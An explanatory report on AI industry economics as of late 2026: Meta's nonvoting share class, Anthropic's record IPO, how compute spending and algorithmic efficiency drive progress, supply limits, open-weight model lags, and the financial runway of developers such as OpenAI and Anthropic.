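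In October 2026, Meta announced a third kind of share, Class C, which carries no votes. After a new company charter takes effect on 19 January 2027, every shareholder will receive one Class C share for each share they hold. Meta can then sell more Class C shares, pay employees with them or use them to buy other companies. Hoffman (2026) noted in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that the shares could also help Meta recruit AI researchers.

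Meta could have raised a great deal by selling ordinary shares without ending Zuckerberg's voting majority. He held 60.6% of the votes, so he would keep a majority until new shares increased the total number of votes by about 21% (0.606 ÷ 0.5 − 1 = 0.21). Gerut reported that Meta could have raised about $700 billion before reaching that point. Selling $95 billion of ordinary shares, the amount Business Standard said Meta was considering, would reduce his share of the votes only to about 58.9%.

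Zuckerberg's consent was the tighter limit. He told the committee of directors negotiating the plan that he wouldn't support a large share sale that reduced his voting power, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*. The talks took eight months and 33 meetings, and the directors at one point discussed resigning. The new shares were also meant to let Zuckerberg raise money for a proposed California wealth tax without giving up votes. He can sell 20% of his Class C shares freely, but to sell any of the rest, he must sell or convert an equal number of voting shares.

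The committee also feared that rivals would raise money from investors first. In its filing, Meta named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, and described "an increasingly challenging environment for raising capital". The company said it had enough money for its current needs. But managers' forecasts to the board in May showed that Meta would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, possibly starting in autumn 2026. Fear of falling behind was a reason to raise money sooner, even while investors were complaining about the spending.

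Some shareholders have sued to block the plan (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). If it goes ahead, new Class C shares will reduce each existing holder's portion of Meta's profit, and investors can still refuse to buy them or demand a lower price. The plan therefore protects Zuckerberg's control but doesn't make Meta independent of the market.

### Did companies cut spending after a fall?

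If investors limit spending, a company should cut its next spending plan, or raise it more slowly, after its share price falls. The fall in Alphabet's share price in July is the clearest test in 2026. Three months later, the company had kept its plan of $195–205 billion, and its quarterly capital spending had risen from $44.9 billion to $51.4 billion. It still expected spending to "increase significantly" in 2027.

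After the 11% fall in October 2025, Meta planned capital spending for 2026 of roughly twice the $72 billion it spent in 2025. It stopped buying back shares and began preparing to raise outside capital. Investors may have influenced how Meta would pay for the expansion, but they didn't prevent it.

Analysts' forecasts of the industry's spending did not fall after July either. When Alphabet's shares first fell, analysts expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend about $724 billion in 2026. By early November, they expected close to $750 billion. For 2027, they had forecast nearly $950 billion in July.

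This is fairly strong evidence that a fall of 7–11% doesn't make a rich company reverse its plans within a few months, but weaker evidence that investors have no influence. Long lead times meant Alphabet could not easily have changed much of its 2026 spending in July. It might also have raised its plan again in October if its shares had gone up. Alphabet's 2027 spending plans, which it will explain with its next results, will be a better test because it can still change more of that year's orders.

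### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public during the November sell-off, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, above its expected range of $70–78. The sale raised about $81 billion, making it the largest listing on record, ahead of SpaceX's in June. Wheatley put the amount at more than $68 billion, probably by valuing the shares at $70. Some of the money went to founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, who each sold more than $280 million of their own shares. Wheatley also reported $26 billion of private share sales.

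| Date | Share price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Anthropic set the offer price |
| 19 November | $111.50 at the opening, $97.17 at the close | First day of trading, with US indexes at seven-month lows |
| 24 November | $81.91 at the close | First fall below the offer price |
| 25 November | $73.85 at the lowest | 11% below the offer price |
| 27 November | About $92 | General rally after Thanksgiving |
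| 3 December | $121.04 at the close | 46% above the offer price |

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). Five days later it was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026). At such a high multiple, the price depends mostly on future growth, so small changes in investors' expectations can move it a lot. Shares also often fall below their offer price after large listings. SpaceX's took about a month to do so, and Facebook's took two trading days in 2012.

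The recovery was even faster than the fall. In the six trading sessions to 3 December, the price rose by nearly 48%. Several things could have contributed:

- The whole market rose after Thanksgiving. BriefTea's *Anthropic Shares Jump 11% Back Above $83 IPO Price* reported that the S&P 500 was heading for its best week in three years.
- The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its main indexes at the end of November. Funds that copy those indexes then had to buy the shares, whatever they thought of the price.
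- Interest in cybersecurity grew, and Anthropic and other technology companies backed a new US encryption standard.

Anthropic's small supply of tradable shares made all of these effects stronger. The first-day figures imply a total of about 18 billion shares, of which the offering made only about 5% available to the public. Investors had traded about 2.3 billion shares by 3 December, more than twice the number offered, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). When so few shares are available, moderate buying or selling can move the price sharply. The price swings in Anthropic's first two weeks of trading are therefore poor evidence of what investors think about its compute commitments.

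Lock-up agreements stop employees and early investors from selling their shares for a set time after a listing, so the supply of shares on the market will grow when those agreements end. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, identified their expiry and sales by insiders as the next test of the share price.

### What a listing changes for a developer

Anthropic keeps the money it raised even if its shares fall. When the price dropped to $73.85, the buyers bore the loss, and Anthropic could still pay for as many chips as before. If its revenue stopped growing, as in the earlier calculation, Anthropic would run out of cash in the first half of 2029 without the offering. The money from the offering would delay that by at most about 14 months, to around the middle of 2030.

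The listing also gives Anthropic a quicker way to raise more. A private company has to negotiate a price with a limited group of investors, while a listed one can sell new shares at close to the market price, sometimes within days. Its employees can eventually sell their shares too, which makes share-based pay more attractive and may save cash. But every later sale depends on the price at the time:

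| Raising another $50 billion | Shares needed | Addition to existing shares |
|---|---|---|
| At $73.85 (low on 25 November) | 677 million | 3.8% |
| At $121.04 (close on 3 December) | 413 million | 2.3% |

Anthropic would have needed to issue 64% more shares to raise the same amount at the lower price, which came only eight days before the higher one. Even so, its total share count would have risen by less than 4%. As with bank loans, a worse price would do far less damage than having no buyers.

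A listed developer is also exposed to news about other companies. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the broker StoneX, told Reuters that a slower data-centre build-out could affect how fast Anthropic develops. Anthropic's suppliers must raise money in the same markets, so a general sell-off could reduce new capacity just when Anthropic's shares are weak. Anthropic's cash would not help if a supplier couldn't finish a data centre.

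OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A month earlier, Meta's directors had warned that rivals were using up the available capital, which is close to the opposite view. Altman wants to sell shares and Meta had to justify a new share class, so both had reasons to say what they did. Completed and planned share sales by SpaceX, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta total about $350 billion. Saudi Aramco's 2019 listing, the largest on record before June 2026, raised $25.6 billion.

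## How far more spending buys faster progress

As of December 2026, the largest companies had not cut their spending plans in response to falling share prices. How much this spending speeds up their models' improvement depends on how much computation each dollar buys and how well researchers use it.

### The growth identity

Researchers combine these effects in a measure called effective training compute. It is the amount of compute that a fixed set of older methods would have needed to produce the same model. A method that gets the same result from half the compute therefore doubles the effective compute of a run. Growth has three parts:

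growth in effective training compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Each term is a yearly multiple, so 3 means tripling. Algorithmic efficiency includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

OpenAI's compute spending roughly tripled in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would triple again in 2026, to $50 billion. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, though it has measured 49% a year since 2023. At the 30% rate, tripling spending buys 3.9 times the computing power, close to the fourfold growth Epoch AI derived from OpenAI's electricity capacity.

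| Yearly multiple | Spending | Computation per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3–10 | 12–39 |
| OpenAI, 2026 plan | 3.1 | 1.3 | 3–10 | 12–41 |
| OpenAI, 2026, if rents rise 30% | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3–10 | 9–31 |
| Developer with a flat budget | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3–10 | 4–13 |

The third row matters because GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. For a developer without long-term contracts, that increase was enough to offset a year of chip improvement.

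The spending figures also cover all of OpenAI's compute, including inference. If research fell from 50% of the total to 40%, training compute would grow by a fifth less than the table implies. Developers face pressure to shift chips from research to serving customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for generated text appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce it.

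### A developer whose budget stays flat

Suppose two developers each start by renting $10 billion of compute a year. One triples its budget every year and the other never raises it. Both pay the same prices and improve their methods at the same rate. The table shows each developer's effective compute as a multiple of its starting level.

| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Flat budget, efficiency tripling yearly | 3.9 | 15 |
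| Tripling budget, efficiency tripling yearly | 11.7 | 137 |
| Time the flat-budget developer needs to catch up to that level | 10 months | 19 months |
| The same delay if efficiency rises tenfold yearly | 5 months | 10 months |

After t years, the delay is

delay = t × ln(growth in spending) ÷ ln(growth in computation per dollar × growth in efficiency)

The developer with a flat budget keeps improving quickly but falls further behind its rival each year. When methods improve faster, it trails by less time, even though the rival still has nine times as much compute after two years.

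A developer that owns its chips can get more from a flat budget because it keeps the old ones. If it buys $10 billion of chips every year, it has 2.3 times its original computing power after one more purchase and 4.0 times after two.

The example's weakest assumption is that both developers improve their methods equally fast. A developer with a third of the compute can run fewer experiments, so to keep up it would need to have better ideas or copy its rival's ideas.

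### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain term in the identity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about a three- or fourfold gain a year, including a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of up to 20-fold, some with error ranges from 2 to 200. It gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

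The estimates vary widely because developers rarely publish their training compute and few tests stay useful long enough to compare models released several years apart. Most studies also miss much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

A tenfold yearly gain seems too large for algorithms alone. It would mean a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, although the two designs are fairly similar. Better data probably accounts for much of the difference. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models.

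Some methods also save more compute at larger scales. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A researcher who measured only the larger run would credit the whole 26-fold gain to the algorithm, even though part of it came from more compute.

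*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates this with a made-up example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The second model would have needed 10²⁶ operations with the 2025 methods, so the measured efficiency gain is a factor of 3.3. At the 2025 scale, however, the new methods only match the old ones using 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a gain of 2.5. A developer with a flat budget would get the smaller gain. The identity therefore understates what spending contributes, because it counts some of the effect of spending as algorithmic progress.

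### What money cannot hurry

A developer can use new capacity only when chips, memory, power and a building are all ready:

capacity in service = the smallest of what the chips, memory, power and buildings can support

With chips for two gigawatts and power for one, it can run one gigawatt, and buying more chips would add nothing.

Accelerators depend on TSMC's factories and on high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A new chip or memory factory usually takes years to build and equip. Until it opens, a larger order mostly changes who gets the existing output.

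New designs also take time to reach large numbers of data centres. In his forum posts, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expected a system that Nvidia had announced for 2027 to be only partly built out in 2028, with most installations complete in 2029. This is one commentator's forecast, but it fits the two years that a gigawatt site takes to build.

Connecting a large site to the grid can take several years where the network is already full. A developer can generate its own electricity in the meantime, but turbines also have waiting lists.

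Installation is the shortest delay. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to turn delivered hardware into working capacity in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of the year. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming a delay of one quarter. The figure would be 12 million with a delay of two quarters.

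A developer can buy computing capacity within weeks if another company gives it up, as SpaceX did for Anthropic. That deal sped up Anthropic's training but did not increase the world's supply of compute.

### When the largest developers run out of room

Frontier developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. OpenAI used an estimated 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. The estimates in the first section add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five largest laboratories, or 38% of the 16 million in operation.

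If a group's compute grows by a factor of g each year and the world's by a factor of w,

share after t years = starting share × (g ÷ w)ᵗ

The group reaches a maximum share after

t = ln(maximum share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(g ÷ w)

From then on, it can't grow faster than the world's supply. The table uses a maximum of 80%, which is arbitrary but leaves some compute for everyone else.

| Case | Starting share | Group's yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to 80% |
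|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Slower world supply | 20% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Slower growth at the two developers | 20% | 3.5 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| All five laboratories growing fourfold | 38% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Small changes in either growth rate move the date by years. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 suggests that its power capacity may already be growing more slowly. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would require capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold in 2024 and 2025.

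Growth in world supply may slow too. Vanguard forecasts that hyperscalers' capital spending will rise by about 42% in 2027 and then level off. If the world's stock of compute triples again in 2026, new installations then follow that forecast, and each dollar buys 30% more every year, the stock would grow about 2.2-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028. If OpenAI and Anthropic still grew fourfold a year, they would reach 80% during 2028, about two years earlier than in Epoch AI's example.

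To keep growing fourfold a year after that, the developers would need the whole industry to grow as fast. Because chips improve by 30% a year, world spending on AI capacity would have to rise about threefold annually (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). It would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to roughly $9.5 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of the world economy. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

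Progress wouldn't stop at that point. Researchers could still train new models with a fixed stock of chips, and the stock would keep growing for years even if spending levelled off.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 learned to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training. Pachocki proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards and acknowledged that publishing the results gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

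The measure, called log-perplexity or loss, is

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

The losses below are from OpenAI's post, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. A lower loss means better prediction, and the last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token.

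| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

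Higher spending can't explain the change by itself. If each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by a fixed amount, loss can fall 7.1 times as fast only with 7.1 times as many tenfold increases a year. Effective compute that had been growing threefold a year would have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year. Under the usual scaling laws, it would have to grow even faster, because each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute.

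The slow early years are part of the explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but its models improved mostly through the later stages of training.

Forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and unused compute within a few months. gw cites Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the fast pace will last only until OpenAI has used up the backlog.

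Part of the jump may also come from how it was measured. OpenAI changed the way its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, which can change the score, and it tested them on only a small amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same results plotted against training compute. Without that chart, outsiders can't separate the effect of spending from the effect of better methods.

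Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, but only as a hypothesis. Anthropic has now released its own loss curve too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress.

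The record is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, but weak evidence of how much of the improvement came from spending more.

### When AI does the research

METR has also examined whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, compute records, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

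The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a competing explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This could account for the start of the acceleration, and METR also thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. The delay explains less if the pace has kept rising during 2026.

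Whatever the cause, a doubling without faster compute growth shows that researchers can still get much more from the chips they have. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that this rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold research back, but the paper adds that such a shortage could still appear later. A method that works in a small test often fails in a large one, so researchers eventually have to try it at full scale.

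AI systems that do research need chips to run on, as well as chips for their experiments. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by the square root of experimental compute. With the same number of human researchers, a developer with twice its rival's compute would work about 1.4 times as fast. If AI did the research, the extra compute would also provide twice as much labour, and the developer would work twice as fast.

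The square roots are only an example, and the argument holds whenever compute supplies both inputs. AI research would help followers by making any fixed level of capability cheaper to reach, but it would also help the developer with the most chips by making a compute advantage over a rival more valuable.

### Why following costs less

Most research compute goes to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, and a follower can skip many of the experiments that failed for the leader. Denain and Wu write that a follower can learn from the leader by reading published papers, hearing rumours, studying how the leader's model behaves or just finding out that something is possible.

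A developer with less compute can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the compute. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

The saving grows with the time a follower waits:

cost of matching a model = original cost ÷ (yearly gain in computation per dollar × yearly gain in efficiency)^(delay in years)

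With a threefold efficiency gain, a follower that waits seven months pays about 45% of the original cost. But efficiency gains may be much larger for developers catching up than for those at the frontier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach a given score and found that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, the same follower would pay 8–17%.

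Several models in Epoch AI's data show how much less compute a follower can use. The last two are Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Capability score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | 122–134 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 | 144–154 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | 146–158 |
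| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | 143–152 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | 145–155 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about an eleventh of the compute. These figures probably make followers look more efficient than they are, because they usually leave out the compute used for any stronger model whose answers went into the training data.

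### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open models trail closed ones on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and counted the days between the two releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the count rises every day until a better open model appears.

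Among earlier open models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, with no steady trend towards zero. In June, Dborin (2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*) extended a line of best fit on a related index and projected a gap of zero for the same day that Raschka measured one of 93 days. Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average delay across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months.

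Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its index since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the delay in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Open models lag most on tests whose questions are not public. *How far behind are open models?* put them 8–10 months behind on those tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work.

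Open models can still be good enough for many customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. They also warned against measuring all models with one set of tests, because each test reflects what mattered when its designers wrote it.

These delays are modest in terms of the growth identity. If the leaders' effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a four-month delay corresponds to a 2.3-fold gap in effective compute, and a ten-month delay to an 8-fold gap. The difference in spending is much larger, but followers have made up most of it by using methods and data that others developed first.

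### Catching up and leading

A follower that can reproduce a model in four months may not have been able to produce it first. Distillation lowers the cost of matching the teacher model but doesn't by itself take the student beyond it. A follower also knows that its target is achievable, while the leader has to pay to test ideas that may fail.

Since 2023, Chinese developers have repeatedly come close to US developers without taking the lead. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index in that time has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

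The published delays are also minimums, because they compare public releases. Leading laboratories finish models before they sell them, and OpenAI's loss record includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2. A laboratory that uses its best model in research for some months before releasing it gains a benefit that followers can't copy from public outputs. The delay would probably grow if leaders released less or blocked distillation more effectively.

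### Ample compute without the lead

More compute has not always produced a better model. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Grok 4 used about 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher. The intervals for the two scores overlap, so the safer conclusion is that the extra compute gave xAI no visible advantage.

Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, though its frontier laboratory could use only part of them. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, close to the leaders but behind GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.

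Amazon plans to spend more than any other company in 2026, yet Raschka found its open model, Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier in December. Most of Amazon's capacity serves cloud customers, so its capital spending is a poor measure of the capacity its own researchers could use.

According to an OpenAI memo, Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 was about 70% of OpenAI's. Its cloud bill that year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka used. Anthropic had increased its compute enormously by then, but it took the lead without first outspending OpenAI for years.

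These cases seem to conflict with the main statistical study. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that higher training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. Company-specific effects, such as better data or engineering, explain 14–18% of the differences among language models in general. But it also found that a single company can train two models whose compute efficiency differs more than 40-fold.

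The results are consistent because they make different comparisons. Training compute has grown by orders of magnitude, so it explains most of the difference between a frontier model and a much smaller one. At the end of 2025, however, OpenAI had only about 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five laboratories in the first section. Differences in efficiency can easily outweigh a gap of that size, but they are much less likely to outweigh a hundredfold gap for long unless the smaller developer can keep copying from the larger one.

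## Which developers can keep paying

A developer can match an older model for a fraction of its original cost. To stay at the frontier it has to keep paying for new research, and compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing three- to fourfold a year. Two calculations give a rough idea of who can afford that:

runway = (cash + committed finance) ÷ yearly cash shortfall

coverage = (revenue − non-compute costs) ÷ compute payments due that year

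Runway is the number of years a developer can keep losing money at a given rate. Committed finance includes undrawn credit and signed investments, but not money the developer still hopes to raise. Coverage is the part of the compute bill that customers pay. At 100% or more, the developer has no shortfall. For a renter with little capital spending, the two are linked:

coverage = 1 − (cash shortfall ÷ compute payments)

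For a company that owns its data centres, the nearest equivalent of coverage is operating cash flow divided by capital spending. In the latest quarter, this ratio was about 147% at Microsoft, 94% at Meta, 82% at Alphabet and 55% at Amazon. Owners pay upfront, so these figures look worse than a renter's would. If its shortfall stays at the latest level, Meta has a runway of almost ten years.

### A renter whose growth halves

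Suppose a developer that rents its compute has revenue of $40 billion and expects it to double each year. Its non-compute costs are 30% of revenue. It has signed compute contracts to match this forecast, and owes $28 billion this year, $56 billion next year and $112 billion in each later year. But revenue grows by only 50% a year.

| $ billion | Revenue | Left after non-compute costs | Compute payments | Coverage | Shortfall |
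|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 40 | 28 | 28 | 100% | 0 |
| Year 1 | 60 | 42 | 56 | 75% | 14 |
| Year 2 | 90 | 63 | 112 | 56% | 49 |
| Year 3 | 135 | 95 | 112 | 84% | 17 |
| Year 4 | 203 | 142 | 112 | 127% | 0 |

The renter needs about $80 billion to get through the three bad years, even though its revenue still grows by half each year. With $60 billion in cash, it would run out before the end of the second year, although dividing that cash by the first year's shortfall gives a runway of more than four years. Runway is therefore only useful with a forecast of the bills. The example assumes that the renter holds other costs to 30% of its lower revenue. If it had already hired for the original plan, coverage would fall to 64% in the first year and 38% in the second.

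Anthropic is less exposed over the next year. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. If growth halved to about 23% a quarter and other cash costs stayed at 27% of revenue, coverage would be about 122%. Growth of roughly 15% a quarter would just give full coverage. With no growth, coverage would be 71%, but Anthropic's cash, credit and share-sale proceeds would last about four years, even with the larger payments due after 2027.

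### How the developers compare

| Developer | Source of cash | Chips | Owned or rented capacity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertising, cloud, new debt and shares | TPUs, some GPUs | Mostly owned | Cloud customers compete with its own researchers for chips |
| Meta | Advertising | Mostly GPUs, some MTIA and TPUs | Owned, with growing rentals | Little outside revenue from its AI capacity |
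| Microsoft and Amazon | Cloud, software and retail | GPUs, Maia, Trainium | Mostly owned | Rely on other developers for leading models |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, business sales, investors | Mostly GPUs; adding Jalapeno and TPUs | Mostly rented | Forecasts require very fast growth |
| Anthropic | Business sales, share sale, suppliers | Trainium, TPUs, GPUs | Mostly rented | Fixed payments, customers who can leave |
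| SpaceX's xAI | Starlink, rent from rivals, debt and shares | Mostly GPUs | Owned | Largest tenants can leave at short notice |
| Alibaba | Retail and cloud | Own chips, Nvidia GPUs | Owned, some overseas | Limited chip supply and weak consumer spending in China |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax | Share sales, sales of model access | Nvidia GPUs, some Chinese chips | Mostly rented | Limited chip supply and low prices |
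| Smaller laboratories, such as Mistral | Investors and business contracts | Mostly GPUs | Mostly rented | Too little revenue for frontier-scale research |

The developers in the first three rows have the safest funding because their older businesses bring in cash whether or not their models lead. The independent developers have to raise money or earn it from AI.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, and then stopped growing. Its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI calculates annualised revenue partly from projected customer usage (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

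People close to OpenAI mainly blamed its stalled revenue growth on the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. That may explain why growth didn't resume, but not why revenue was flat in October, because 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) dates the model's release to 17 November. GPT-6 had sold well after its release in September, and in October OpenAI still expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year.

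Some parts of OpenAI's business are still growing. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users, and annualised advertising revenue has risen from $2 billion to $3 billion, but that is only about 6% of total revenue. OpenAI also reversed a decision to stop supplying models to the coding company Cursor, which SpaceX has bought.

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI would use $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. Revenue for 2026 should be about $35 billion. If compute costs the $50 billion that OpenAI planned, coverage is 10%. If the whole overrun of about $20 billion goes to extra compute, coverage is 36%.

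OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion for 2027, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. If revenue started the year at an annualised $50 billion, it would have to grow about 12% a month to reach that total, ending the year at an annualised rate of about $190 billion.

A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of it is cash or easily sold investments, and OpenAI keeps to its planned costs of about $145 billion, its runway depends on revenue as follows:

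| OpenAI in 2027 | Revenue, $ billion | Shortfall, $ billion | Runway, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company forecast | 105 | 40 | 3.3 |
| Growth is half the forecast | 70 | 75 | 1.7 |
| Revenue stays at November's pace | 50 | 95 | 1.4 |

The lower rows are pessimistic because in those cases OpenAI would need less capacity for customers and could postpone some spending. They are also more pessimistic than Anthropic's no-growth case, because that case counted only committed compute payments. Even so, OpenAI is much less able than Anthropic to absorb a bad year.

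OpenAI's long-term spending plans have changed several times. In February, it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion, 43% more, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The two figures may cover different things. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives $750 billion for commitments through 2030, but not enough detail to reconcile that figure with either of the others.

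Between May and July, OpenAI also lowered its forecast of negative free cash flow for 2026–2030 from $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan says spending could rise while cash use fell because partners finance much of the hardware. If the July total still holds, OpenAI will use $233 billion from 2027 to 2030. Its $130 billion would run out in the first half of 2029, and it would need to raise roughly $100 billion more to cover its cash use through 2030.

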